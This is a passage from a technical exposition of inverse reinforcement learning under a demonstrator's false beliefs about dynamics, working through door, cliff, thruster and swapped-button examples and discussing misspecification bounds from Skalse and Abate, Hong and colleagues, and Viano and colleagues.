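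This false belief is unlikely to last. The person thinks trying the door would take only one step more than using the corridor, and a soft-optimal chooser picks an option that much worse about 27% of the time. On average, they would try the door within four evenings and find that it opens. The penalty of 7 therefore applies only to a short record, or to a person who doesn't learn from finding the door open.

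A person who has never considered the door is in a different position. It is not among their options, so they take the corridor every evening without exception. A learner that assumes they are choosing between two routes gives the corridor a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(6 − k))

where k is the penalty on the door and 6 is the number of steps the door saves. This probability rises with k and approaches 1 but never reaches it. Whatever penalty the learner tries, a larger one explains the record better, so the likelihood has no maximum. Steinhardt and Evans describe this failure in words: if a learner wrongly believes that someone could have taken an action, it may infer that they highly value not taking it.

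Something other than the data has to set the size of the penalty. In Bayesian IRL that is the prior, which says how plausible each reward function was before anyone saw the behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans give the standard rule:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Suppose the learner starts with an exponential prior on the penalty, under which larger values are steadily less plausible. After 30 evenings, the most probable penalty is 9.4 if the prior's mean is 1, and 11.7 if it is 10. Ten times as many evenings would add 2.3 to either figure. The true penalty is zero, so more data move the estimate further from the truth.

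Many learners have no explicit prior. Hong and colleagues note that maximum-likelihood methods are common because they handle large problems better than methods that track a full distribution over rewards. With a maximum-likelihood method, the penalty grows until it meets some other limit unrelated to how the person feels about doors, such as the edge of the search range, a term in the training objective that discourages large weights, or the engineer stopping the training.

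A learner that could consider the correct explanation would come to favor it, but slowly. With a penalty of 9.4, the learner assigns a full month of corridor walks a probability of about 36%. A model in which the door never occurred to the person assigns the same month a probability of 100%, which is less than three times as high. A modest prior preference for models in which people know their options could outweigh that difference. Steinhardt and Evans note more generally that a large change in the model of a person may change its predictive accuracy very little.

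The cliff example has a milder version of the problem when data are scarce. The person who exaggerates the danger takes the safe route so reliably that there is a 93% chance of a month with no cliff walks. In such a month, the likelihood keeps rising as the penalty for falling grows and has no maximum, just as with the door penalty. The learner would infer the figure of 1,000 from a record long enough to include some cliff walks. Before that, the estimate also depends heavily on the prior.

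### A penalty on the door or a bonus for the corridor

So far, the learner has explained the choices by a penalty on the door. As with the walker's two paths, a bonus on the other route would explain them equally well. If k is the door penalty and b is the corridor bonus, the learner can infer from the choices of the person who thinks the door is painted on that k + b = 7, but not how to divide the 7 between them. It would infer an apparent aversion if it assigned all 7 to the door penalty, or a spurious goal if it assigned all 7 to the corridor bonus.

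The prior determines how the total is divided between the door penalty and the corridor bonus. If the designer gives both numbers bell-shaped priors of equal width centred on zero, the learner splits the total evenly, 3.5 and 3.5. If the designer thinks feelings about corridors vary twice as widely as feelings about doors, the learner infers a door penalty of 1.4 and a corridor bonus of 5.6. The split rests mostly on the designer's guess about how much people in general differ, which was made without observing this person.

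The way the designer defines the features can matter more than that guess. The corridor has nine steps and the door is a single event. If the learner assigns a weight w to each corridor step and k to the door, it needs k + 9w = 7. Changing w has nine times the effect of the same change in k, so a learner that minimizes the sum of squared weights relies almost entirely on the corridor. It infers 0.77 for each corridor step and only 0.09 for the door, and so concludes that the person likes corridors, mainly because the corridor is long.

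If the person has never considered the door and the total is larger, at 11.7, putting all of it on the corridor gives each step there a reward of 1.3. This exceeds the penalty for taking a step, so an undiscounted planner would walk up and down the corridor forever instead of going home. A learner that predicted every step would move some of the total back to the door, because the person doesn't behave this way, but a learner that compares only whole routes would not make that correction.

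How the error is divided between the door penalty and the corridor bonus also determines which new situations the planner gets wrong. In a building where a door leads home in 3 steps and an ordinary path takes 8, a planner with the full door penalty values the door at −10 and wrongly takes the path, while a planner with the full corridor bonus takes the door. If the choice is between an ordinary path of 5 steps and a corridor of 10, the full corridor bonus raises the corridor's value to −3, and the planner sends the person twice as far as necessary. An even split gets both buildings right because an adjustment of 3.5 is too small to reverse either choice. This result depends partly on the numbers chosen, but an error spread over several features is less likely to reverse any one decision, unless a new setting brings those features together again.

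Belief in a shortcut that doesn't exist reverses the signs. Suppose the door is painted on but the person thinks it opens. They value pushing it at −3, whereas the true value is −10, so the learner infers a bonus of 7 for pushing a wall. A dislike of the corridor can't explain the push, because the person has to walk the corridor either way. Marklund and Van Roy describe a richer case on a 5-by-5 grid. Two simulated people want a robot to reach the top right corner, but one of them thinks the robot can pass through an outer wall and come out on the opposite side. The robot needs at least 8 moves from the bottom left corner, but the person with the false belief thinks it needs only 2, and so values that corner highly. Under the matched-dynamics assumption, a learner would tend to put a reward there, as at the left edge in their treasure example.

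An agent's mistake about the present state can, in the same way, lead a learner to infer a goal the agent doesn't have. In a task from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), an agent can see whether a restaurant is open only when the restaurant's room is in view. The agent starts within sight of a Chinese restaurant, walks through a second room to a third that has a Japanese restaurant, then turns round and goes to the Chinese one. This walk is good evidence that the agent wanted Japanese food most if the Japanese restaurant is closed, but it suggests weak or inconsistent preferences if the restaurant is open. A learner that assumed the agent knew about the closure from the start would make the same error as in the closed-cafe example and infer that something else in the third room attracted the agent.

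People seem to consider both false beliefs and preferences when they explain an agent's behavior, even without prompting. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed people an agent's route to a place to eat and asked them to explain it in writing, without telling them what the agent liked or whether its beliefs were accurate. False beliefs and preferences both rated above time inconsistency, meaning a change of plan as a temptation gets closer. A model that could represent all of these explanations agreed with people on the three most likely ones. It could do so because its designers let it infer false beliefs, which the learners in the cliff and door examples could not do.

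## Worked control cases: misjudged strength and confused directions

Someone steering a craft chooses both a direction and how hard to push, so they can be wrong by a little or a lot. In the cases below, the craft sits on a line. A push of size u moves it a distance ku, where k is the true gain, and then it stops. The person believes the push will move it k_H u and chooses the push that is best under that belief. The cases include random error in the person's choices only where it changes the result.

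### A single push

The craft starts at 0 and the person wants it at 10. They believe one unit of thrust moves it 2 units, but the true figure is 1.6, so when they apply 5 units of thrust, the craft stops at 8. If a learner uses the true figure and models the person as knowing it too, it will infer that they wanted the craft at 8.

If the same person starts at 20, they apply 5 units in the other direction and stop at 12, so the learner now places the goal at 12. The general rule is

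inferred goal = start + (k / k_H) × (true goal − start)

Here k/k_H is 0.8, so the inferred goal always lies four fifths of the way from the start to the real goal. A real preference for a place would not change with the starting point. A learner can use this difference only if the record contains different starting points, and their arrangement matters. Suppose the learner must infer a single goal from the whole record. With equal numbers of trips from 0 and 20, the best fit is 10, which is correct, and the misses of 2 on either side look like clumsiness. With equal numbers from only 0 and 5, the best fit is 8.5.

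The learner can also misjudge how much the person cares about accuracy. Suppose the person's loss is their squared distance from the goal, and they choose soft-optimally, so their pushes vary a little. For trips from 0, the loss they expect from a push that actually lands the craft at y is (1.25y − 10)², which equals 1.56(y − 8)². The learner therefore infers a goal at 8 and a concern for accuracy 1.56 times as strong as the real one. The landings cluster more tightly than the person expects because each unit of thrust moves the craft less than they think.

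Hong and colleagues simulated a richer version of this mistake in Lunar Lander. The unknown reward parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilot misjudged how much acceleration a unit of power gives. They write in the main text that the craft stops short when the pilot overestimates the thrusters, as in the example here, but in the appendix that it stops short when the pilot underestimates them. Either could be true of a craft that has to brake, since a pilot who thinks the thrusters are weak may start braking too early. Without momentum, only an overestimate can make the craft stop short.

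A learner that already knows the goal is 10 needs another explanation for a push that stops at 8, and the obvious one is that pushing is tiring. Suppose the person's cost is

(remaining error)² + ρu²

where ρ is the cost of effort. A push of 5 is then the best choice if ρ is 0.64. If the learner has to infer both the goal and the effort cost, and every trip starts at 0, any pair with goal = 8 + 3.125ρ fits equally well. The person could want to reach 8 and not mind effort, or want to reach 12 and mind it a lot (ρ = 1.28).

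Psychologists face a similar ambiguity in real tasks of this kind. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) uses the cost β(s − r)² + (1 − β)r², where s is the distance to the target and r is the distance achieved. Ignoring noise in perception and movement, a person with this cost aims for a fraction β of the distance. At β = 0.8 they stop at 8, and the cost is equivalent to ρ = 0.64. The false belief in this model is about how far away targets tend to be, rather than what a push does, but it has the same effect, because a person who expects near targets will undershoot far ones. Across 100 simulated datasets, estimates were poor when both the belief and the effort cost were unknown, and fixing either at its true value made the estimate of the other much more accurate.

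They also fitted the model to people. In one task, participants held down a button to slide a simulated puck, and the length of the press determined how far it went. One participant tended to undershoot slightly, and comparing seven cost functions, two of which included effort, did not reveal why. A participant who threw bean bags overshot near targets and undershot far ones. A belief that pulls every estimate towards a typical distance could produce that pattern, but a misjudged gain alone could not, because it scales every throw by the same factor.

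### Repeated correction

Now suppose the person sees where the craft stopped and pushes again. They are 2 units short, so they apply 1 unit of thrust and the craft moves 1.6. The error has shrunk from 10 to 2 to 0.4, and one more push reduces it to 0.08. A learner that infers the goal from where the craft finally stops will be almost exactly right.

People who can correct themselves seem to end up in the right place on average. In *Internal models in active self-motion estimation*, participants steered a sled to line themselves up with a remembered target, while the experimenters varied how strongly the sled responded. The average error was 0.3 cm or less in each of the three conditions. An observer who looked only at those averages would be unlikely to detect a false belief about the steering.

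The individual pushes are still too weak, though. The first was 5, when 6.25 would have finished the job. With a remaining error of e, the person has no effort cost and minimises (e − k_H u)², so they choose

u = e / k_H

The learner assumes that the person minimises (e − ku)² + ρu². Setting the derivative to zero gives

u = ke / (k² + ρ)

The two agree when

ρ̂ = k(k_H − k)

With a true gain of 1.6 and a believed gain of 2, the inferred effort penalty is 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. The person seems to dislike effort, although they don't mind it at all. The remaining error cancels out of the formula, so every push implies the same penalty from any starting point, and the learner fits the whole record perfectly.

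This agrees with the distortion formula. The person's believed loss is (e − 2u)² and the real one is (e − 1.6u)², so the false term in the reward is 0.8eu − 1.44u². On the first push it equals 4, the square of the 2-unit miss that the person didn't expect. Many learners leave out the eu term, the product of error and effort. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues, 2025), for example, omits it for simplicity. Without that term, a learner can still reproduce the pushes exactly, but only by inferring an effort penalty that the person doesn't have.

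Their model is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard tool of control engineering for tasks with many steps, linear dynamics and squared costs. In one dimension, its rule for the best push is

u = kPe / (k²P + ρ)

where P is the total future cost of one unit of squared error. On the last push P is 1, which gives the one-step rule above. If the learner assumes that the person plans for an endless task, P comes to 1.25 and the inferred effort cost is k_H(k_H − k), or 0.8. Someone who plans ahead has more reason to get rid of the error now, so the learner needs a larger effort cost to explain the weak push. The person's own behaviour is the same in both cases, because they expect each push to finish the job.

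A real effort cost ρ changes the one-step formula to

ρ̂ = k(k_H − k) + ρ(k / k_H)

When the real effort cost is 1 and the person believes the gain is 2, the inferred effort cost is 1.44. Some learners can't report this result because they don't infer the effort cost. According to Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, earlier studies mainly took the effort cost as given and inferred the cost of error. If such a learner fixes the effort cost at its correct value of 1, it has to lower the weight on accuracy from 1 to 0.69, which makes the person seem careless instead of lazy.

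Researchers also infer cost weights from people's movements. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that do this for arm reaching, assuming the motion is optimal. If a person is using an unfamiliar tool, part of the inferred effort cost could arise because they misjudge what the tool does.

A false effort penalty does the most harm when the controls get weaker. On the original craft, a planner with an effort penalty of ρ = 0.64 covers 80% of the remaining distance with each push, as the person did. The same planner covers only 50% on a craft with a gain of 0.8, and 94% on one with a gain of 3.2. The person would want each push to cover the full remaining distance on all three craft.

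### When the inferred cost is negative

Suppose the person underestimates the thrusters instead and believes the gain is 1.25. They apply 8 units of thrust and the craft goes to 12.8. They push back and reach about 9.2, then forward to about 10.2. (In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, a user who ignores inertia also swings back and forth around the target.) The formula gives ρ̂ = 1.6 × (1.25 − 1.6) = −0.56, so the person seems to enjoy effort for its own sake.

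This solution works on the original craft, where a push of 8 minimises the inferred cost, but it is dangerous anywhere else. With a gain of 0.8, a planner that used it would aim for 10 and send the craft to 80. With a gain below about 0.75, the reward for effort outweighs any penalty for missing, so the planner would push without limit.

Designers therefore have good reason to rule out negative effort costs, and the usual theory does so from the start. Geadah and colleagues require a positive cost, as does *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (Yu, Ni and Jiang, 2026). The output of a learner restricted in this way depends on what else the learner can change.

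If the goal is known and the smallest permitted effort cost is zero, the learner estimates a cost of zero. It then predicts a first push of 6.25, which leaves 1.75 of the actual push unexplained. Zero happens to be right for this person, but the learner would also estimate zero for someone with a positive effort cost below about 0.44. A learner with an adjustable noise level treats the unexplained force as random error, although all of this person's pushes are too strong by the same 28%.

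If the learner must also estimate the goal, some of the error ends up in that estimate. From any one push, it would infer that the person was aiming for the place where the craft next stopped. A learner that weights the first three pushes equally averages the stopping points, 12.8, 9.2 and 10.2, and puts the goal at about 10.7.

A third possibility arises from how the learner fixes the scale of the costs, which it must do because doubling every cost leaves behaviour unchanged. Yu and colleagues fix the size of the effort cost, which in one dimension means setting it to 1. The learner then has to raise the weight on accuracy because it can't lower the effort cost. A weight of 10 predicts a first push of 6.02 and a weight of 100 predicts 6.23. Larger weights always fit slightly better, but none is large enough to match the actual push, as happened with the door penalty. Although the person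 overshot by 2.8 units, the learner infers that they care about almost nothing except accuracy.

*Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) gives a test of whether any quadratic cost could produce an observed rule for choosing pushes. When none can, its method returns the cost that leaves the least of the control unexplained. If a researcher reports only the fitted cost, readers can't tell whether it fully explains the control.

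The methods of Yu and colleagues and Geadah and colleagues handle dynamics that are unknown to the learner, but both assume that the person plans with the correct dynamics. Geadah and colleagues show that in an endless task, observations of the state alone cannot separate the dynamics from the costs. Yu and colleagues show that a deadline can help, because the best response to a given error then changes as time runs out. In the present example, a successful method would find the craft's actual gain of 1.6, but it would still attribute the weak or strong pushes to the person's preferences.

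### Swapped directions

A corridor has nine squares, numbered from −4 at the left end to 4 at the right. A person starts in the middle and wants to reach the right end, and each step gives a reward of −1. One button moves them left and the other moves them right, but they believe the reverse. Suppose they choose between the buttons soft-optimally, valuing each as if all later choices will be perfect. They think the left button will bring them a step nearer the right end and the right button will take them a step further away, a difference of 2 in value, so they press left with odds of e², or about 7.4, to 1.

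Each press actually moves the person left. Under the true dynamics, someone who wanted the left end would press the same button with the same probability in every square along the way, so the record is exactly what the learner would expect from that person. Each left press multiplies the odds that the person wants the left end rather than the right by 7.4. If the person presses left four times and reaches the wall, the odds are about 3,000 to 1.

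Different starting points don't expose the mistake here, because the person heads for the left end from all of them. If the real goal is instead in the middle of the corridor, say at square 2, the person drifts to the left end when starting at 0 and presses against the right wall when starting at 4. No single goal explains both behaviors, but a penalty on square 2 does, so the learner infers that the person is avoiding the place they want to be. Gong found the same reversal in simulation with "up" and "down" swapped, and Reddy and colleagues also simulated users with scrambled buttons.

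On the open line, swapping the directions means setting k_H = −k, so the earlier formulas still apply. The table compares the three beliefs for a true gain of 1.6, a start at 0 and a goal at 10.

| Believed gain | Inferred goal after a single push | Remaining error after each correction | Inferred effort cost if the goal is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Shrinks to 20% | 0.64 |
| 1.25 | 12.8 | Shrinks to 28% and changes side | −0.56 |
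| −1.6 (swapped) | −10 | Doubles | None fits |

For the swapped case, the effort formula gives a penalty of −5.12, which is a reward for effort so large that the observed push would be the worst available choice instead of the best. No effort penalty can explain the push, so the learner has to reverse the goal.

The mistakes also have different effects on a helper such as an autopilot. An autopilot that inferred a displaced goal would leave the person 2 units short, and one that inferred a false effort cost would get them there slowly. One that inferred a reversed goal would take them to the wrong end of the corridor, and a better autopilot would do so more reliably.

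### What feedback corrects

Feedback during the task can correct the craft's position, the person's belief, or both. The repeated pushes above correct only the position. They succeed whenever k/k_H is between 0 and 2, so a person can be very wrong about the thrusters and still arrive. Outside that range, repeated pushes move the craft farther away or, at exactly 2, back and forth between two points.

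The formulas also assume that the belief stays the same. Reddy and colleagues make this assumption in their own method, and consider it reasonable for someone who has practised with a system but still finds it unintuitive. *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* provides some support for it. Participants steered to a remembered place in virtual reality, using a joystick that sometimes controlled velocity and sometimes acceleration. They failed to adapt fully to the changes, despite continuous sensory feedback, and a biased estimate of the dynamics explained the results well. But the dynamics changed at random from trial to trial, which gave participants less chance to learn than most real controls would. Beliefs can change with practice, and *Human Motor Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Tasks* (2024) models how people gradually learn which finger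 movements will drive a cursor to a target.

A changing belief looks like a changing preference. If the believed gain falls from 2 to 1.8 to 1.7 over three pushes, the inferred effort cost falls from 0.64 to 0.32 to 0.16, as if the person minded effort less each time. A learner that assumes fixed preferences has to fit a single cost to all the pushes. If the person learns the true gain from the first push and gets the second exactly right, a least-squares fit to both still gives an effort cost of 0.61, because the first push was four times as large and dominates the fit. If the learner can make the cost depend on the size of the push, it may infer that the person dislikes only large ones.

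Swapped directions are much easier to notice than a misjudged gain. In the corridor, the person can see after one press that they moved the wrong way. If they notice after two presses and then press right six times to reach their goal, the learner favours the correct end by about 3,000 to 1 and treats the first two presses as slips. The full reversal happens only if the record is short, feedback is delayed or the person can't see where they are going. A person who overestimates the thrusters by 25% has much less reason to reconsider, since three pushes bring the craft within 0.1 of the target.

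## Theorems on how large the error can be

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that any difference between the learner's dynamics and those the demonstrator plans with, however small, can lead to an inferred reward that ranks policies very differently from the true one. Hong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a better model of the person puts a tighter limit on the error in the inferred reward, and they apply this result to false beliefs about dynamics. The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of reward functions and different measures of error.

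### Rewards that cancel out under a false belief

Skalse and Abate use two rules for turning a reward function into a policy. The learner assumes the person follows rule f, but the person actually follows rule g. When the person has a false belief about the dynamics, f uses the true dynamics T and g uses the believed dynamics T_H. The learner observes the policy g(R), where R is the true reward, and returns a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) is the same policy.

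In 2023, Skalse and Abate counted f as robust to g only if R̂ always had exactly the same optimal policies as R or, in a stricter version, ranked all policies in the same order. No standard choice rule passes that test when the dynamics are wrong, but a near miss fails it just as a complete reversal does. In 2024 they therefore measured how far R̂ is from R, and defined f as ε-robust to g if the distance never exceeds ε. (The definition also requires f to pass the same test on people who really do follow f, and to be able to explain every policy that g produces.)

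The STARC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Changes that preserve the ranking do not affect the distance. These include doubling every reward, potential shaping, and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

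For example, suppose a ferry lands at the north pier or the south pier with equal probability, but its passengers believe the chance of north is 0.51. Staying home gives a reward of 0. A tourist gets a reward of 1 wherever the ferry lands. A trader gets 99 at the north pier, where the buyers are, and −101 at the south pier. The trader's expected reward under this belief is 0.51 × 99 − 0.49 × 101 = 1, the same as the tourist's, so both take the ferry with odds of e to 1. Their rewards differ only by redistribution under the passengers' belief.

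Under the true probabilities, the trip is worth 0.5 × 99 − 0.5 × 101 = −1 to the trader, who would do better to stay at home. A learner that plans with those probabilities sees the same behaviour from both people and infers that the ferry is worth 1 to each of them. This is right for the tourist, but it ranks the trader's two options in the wrong order. The distortion formula multiplies the error of 0.01 in the probability by the difference of 200 between the outcomes, which gives a false term of 2, equal to the gap between the inferred value of 1 and the true value of −1.

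A smaller error in the passengers' belief about the ferry doesn't help if the rewards can be larger. If they believe that the chance is 0.501, a trader with rewards of 999 and −1,001 still expects 1 but gets −1 on average. Skalse and Abate put no limit on the rewards, so for any false belief, however close to the truth, there is someone whom the learner misreads this badly.

The general theorem covers optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy choice. If T and T_H differ for even one action in one state, none of these rules is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This is because two people can behave identically under T_H while their rewards rank policies in nearly opposite orders under T, at a distance close to 1. The learner returns the same reward for both people, and no single reward can be much closer than 0.5 to both of theirs. An arbitrary reward function would typically be about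 0.5 away too, so the worst-case guarantee is no better than what an arbitrary guess would typically achieve.

Skalse and Abate also describe a grid where every move goes where the person intends, but the person believes each move is equally likely to go straight, diagonally to one side, or diagonally to the other. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed on the left. Under the false belief, choosing right is worth 1 with either function, because the second gives an average of (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. Diagonal moves never actually happen, so a person with the second reward function keeps choosing right and gets −1 each time.

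The problem can still arise when rewards are defined on state-action pairs. Skalse and Abate point out that redistribution alone then has no effect, because such rewards cannot depend on where the ferry lands, but that redistribution combined with shaping can still have one. In the ferry example, the trader could earn the 99 or lose the 101 by selling goods after landing. The gain or loss would then be a reward for the next action, and the trader would board the ferry exactly as often as before.

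The guarantee fails even for people with correct beliefs when the learned reward is transferred to an environment with different dynamics. A trader who knows that the two piers are equally likely, and who gets 101 at the north pier and −99 at the south, also expects 1 from the trip. If the chance of landing at the north pier drops to 0.4, the trip is worth 1 to the tourist and −19 to this trader, and the learner had no way to tell them apart by their earlier behaviour. So only the part of the theorem about the original environment isolates the effect of false beliefs. By contrast, Skalse and Abate note that a learner can assume the wrong amount of randomness in Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy choice and still recover the right ranking of policies in that environment.

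### A limit that tightens as the model improves

Hong and colleagues start from a much narrower problem. The learner knows the form of the reward function and has to estimate only its parameters θ, such as the value of a goal. A learner with a correct model of the person would find exactly one best estimate. Their Theorem 3 gives a limit on the expected squared error:

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

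Here θ* is the true parameter and θ̂ is the learner's estimate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the person's action probabilities are from those the learner's model predicts for someone with the true reward. It is averaged over states, with more weight on those the person visits often. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as θ changes. If behaviour hardly depends on θ, c is close to zero and the limit on the error is very loose.

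The limit can be close to the actual error. In the earlier choice between a safe prize worth 1 and an attempt at a goal worth 3, the attempt succeeds half the time. If the person believes it succeeds 60% of the time, they make the attempt 69% of the time, while the learner's model predicts 62% for the true goal value. The divergence is about 0.010. If the goal can be worth anything from 1 to 5, c is about 0.037, and the theorem limits the error to 0.73. The learner infers a goal worth 3.6, an error of 0.6.

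The theorem limits the squared error, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the limit on the error itself. Hong and colleagues write that refining the model will monotonically improve the inferred reward. This claim is stronger than the theorem, because an upper limit can fall without the error falling at every step.

The theorem requires strong log-concavity, meaning that for both the person and the learner's model, the log-probability of every action must curve downward in θ at a rate of at least c. Hong and colleagues explain this to mean that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it cannot become more attractive again. The condition fails in their example of a deterministic 3-by-3 grid with no discounting, where going up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer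 who sees someone go up cannot tell whether θ is 2 or 8, because going up is worth 8 in either case. If that choice is the main evidence, a slight error in the learner's model of the person can move the estimate from one value to the other.

Nobody in this grid has an unusual bias, so the condition can fail even for an ordinary soft-optimal chooser. The log-probability of an action is Q − V. In a one-off choice with a reward proportional to θ, Q is linear in θ and V curves upward, so Q − V curves downward, as the theorem requires. In a longer task, Q includes the value of later choices and can also curve upward, so Q − V may curve either way. Skalse and Abate call the condition opaque and complain that Hong and colleagues do not settle whether it should normally hold. Hong and colleagues report that many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments, but that is evidence only about those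 tasks.

Theorem 2 shows that without the condition, the learner's estimate of θ can be far from the true value even when the divergence is tiny. The theorem concerns continuous actions, such as the strength of a push. For any record of such actions, Hong and colleagues construct a person who favours the recorded actions more than the learner expects, but only within tiny intervals around them and only when θ has one particular value. Narrowing the intervals can make the divergence as small as one likes, even in the worst state, while the recorded actions remain this person's most likely choices. In their illustration, the learner sees a single action and infers a θ near 1 when the true value is near 0.

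(They state the squared error as more than half the largest squared distance between two parameters. For a single parameter, the construction supports only a quarter: if θ lies between 1 and 4 and the estimate is 2.5, the error cannot exceed 1.5.)

This construction is a weak reason to worry about people with false beliefs about dynamics. Such a belief exists before anyone records the behaviour, so its effects cannot be limited to the recorded actions, and they do not occur for just one value of θ. The constructed person would also be detectable from a long record, because nearly all their actions would fall outside the tiny intervals. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

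Skalse and Abate find a more ordinary source of the same instability. Someone who barely cares what happens chooses almost at random, so a very small change in their behaviour can make the learner infer a slight dislike instead of a slight liking. The two reward functions are numerically close, but they rank policies in opposite orders. Requiring every reward function to have the same overall size does not solve this, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of parts that don't affect behaviour.

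### Putting numbers into the bound

Theorem 3 takes the divergence as given. To link it to false beliefs, Hong and colleagues derive Corollary 4:

average divergence ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ)²

|A| is the number of actions, and R_max is the largest size of any reward. To get Δ_P, one adds up the absolute differences between the believed and the true next-state probabilities for each action in each state, and takes the largest total. In the lava grids described earlier, there are five actions, R_max is 3 and γ is 0.98. If the person believes that 25% of moves go wrong instead of the true 30%, Δ_P is 0.1, since 5 percentage points are missing from some outcomes and added to another. The corollary then gives

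2 × 5 × 3 × 0.1 / 0.02² = 7,500

When goal values are restricted to between 1 and 4 and the true value is 3, the squared error cannot exceed 4. The combined bound therefore rules nothing out unless c is above 3,750.

The figure of 7,500 is larger than any possible divergence between two soft-optimal policies in such a task. With rewards between −3 and 3, two actions in the same state can differ in value by at most 6 / 0.02 = 300. The least likely of five actions therefore has a probability of at least e⁻³⁰⁰ / 5, which limits the divergence to about 302 whatever the person believes. The corollary improves on this limit only if Δ_P is below about 0.004, which corresponds to a person thinking that 29.8% of moves go wrong when the true figure is 30%.

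The bound is loose because of the squared term (1 − γ)². At γ = 0.98, a stream of rewards is worth up to 50 times a single reward, so a person whose believed probabilities are only slightly wrong can still badly misjudge the next state's value. The proof also allows the same misjudgement to recur at every later step, which contributes another factor of 50. In real tasks, these two worst cases rarely occur together. Corollary 4 therefore shows that the limit on the divergence shrinks in proportion to the error in the believed probabilities, but it gives no useful guarantee about the size of the reward error.

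The proof also omits a term when it assumes that V cannot exceed R_max / (1 − γ), which is 150 here. The log-sum-exp in the soft Bellman equation can add log 5, about 1.6, at each step, so V can reach about 230. The corollary still holds, because a false belief matters only through differences in value between next states. The extra term raises the highest and lowest possible values equally, so every value still lies within 150 of the midpoint. The factor |A| is unnecessary, since changing every Q by at most some amount cannot change V by more than that amount. Without it, the bound is 1,500, which is still about five times the largest possible divergence.

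### Experts who live under other dynamics

Viano and colleagues prove a limit on lost performance in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. They compare two learners in the same environment. One has seen an expert act in that environment, and the other has seen an expert act in a different one. Judged by the true reward, their policies differ in value by at most

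γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

where d is the distance between the two environments' dynamics, calculated in the same way as Δ_P. With the numbers used above, the limit is 735, although no two policies could differ by more than 300.

Viano and colleagues give an example in which the loss is much smaller than their bound. In the learner's environment, a good action always leads to a state worth 1 per step, and a bad action always leads to a state worth −1. In the expert's environment, the good action leads to the bad state 10% of the time, so the expert, who always chooses the good action, ends up there on one run in ten. The learner tries to visit each state as often as the expert did, which in its own environment requires choosing the bad action 10% of the time. Viano and colleagues describe their bound as tight. The loss in this example does grow in proportion to d, but at γ = 0.98 it is about 10,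 compared with a bound of 490.

The robust algorithm models the difference in dynamics as an opponent who takes control on a fraction 1 − α of moves and makes the worst move available under the current reward estimate. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the player and opponent together visit the states as often as the expert did, then keeps only the player's policy. In the example, an opponent who controls 10% of moves accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the player can choose the good action every time and the loss disappears. The general bound for the robust algorithm is looser than the bound for the standard one, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

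Those experiments used four grids with a separate reward for each square, a fifth grid with rewards that depended on nearby coloured objects, and a continuous version. In the five grids, Viano and colleagues made the expert land in a random square on up to 20% of moves and the learner on up to 10%. The standard method did worse as the two environments differed more, while the robust method performed closer to a planner that knew the true reward. When the expert faced little noise, the robust method was sometimes slightly worse because it guarded against disturbances that did not occur. The main comparison somewhat favours the robust method, since it shows the best of four values of α. A user would need at least a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics to choose α.

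None of these experts is mistaken about the dynamics. A driver on an icy road and a driver who wrongly thinks the road is icy may plan the same way, but only the first one skids. In the example, the good action always works, and someone who wrongly believes it fails 10% of the time still prefers it. If they always take the action they think best, the learner sees no visits to the bad state and loses nothing. The robust algorithm would be a poor choice for this record, because its opponent would force visits to the bad state that the person never made. Skalse and Abate describe the algorithm as designed to be more robust to misspecification, but it is not designed for false beliefs.

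The two cases look alike when the demonstrator avoids the action in question. A walker who takes the detour every evening leaves the same record whether the cliff path is dangerous or they only think it is. A bound of the same form also applies to people who choose optimally given a false belief. Acting on that belief lowers their expected return by at most twice the bound above, with Δ_P in place of d, and a learner that copies them in the same environment loses no more than that. This does not limit the error in the inferred reward.

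### Which comes first, the person or the belief

Skalse and Abate fix the false belief and then look for a person whom the learner misreads. Smaller errors do help if the person is fixed first. If the trader with rewards of 99 and −101 believes the chance of landing at the north pier is 0.501 instead of 0.51, they expect a reward of −0.8 from the ferry and mostly stay at home. The learner then ranks their options correctly.

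The distortion formula gives a simple limit for any one person. The false term at a given step can be no larger than

½ × (total error in the next-state probabilities) × (highest value − lowest value)

where the values are those the person attaches to the possible next states, including any reward for getting there. For the original trader, this is ½ × 0.02 × 200 = 2, the exact size of the error. As the person's beliefs approach the truth, the false term goes to zero and the ranking in the original environment becomes correct, unless the person was indifferent to begin with. In 2023, Skalse and Abate supposed that nearly correct dynamics would give similar rankings, and for any one person that is right. Their later theorem shows that no single threshold for "nearly correct" works for everybody.

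In Hong and colleagues' grids, with rewards between 0 and 3, the values of two next states can differ by at most 150. If a person underestimates the slip rate by 5 percentage points, the reward inferred for a move could therefore be off by up to about 7.4. The values of neighbouring squares usually differ by much less than 150, except beside the lava, where one slip can make the person lose all the reward they hoped to collect.

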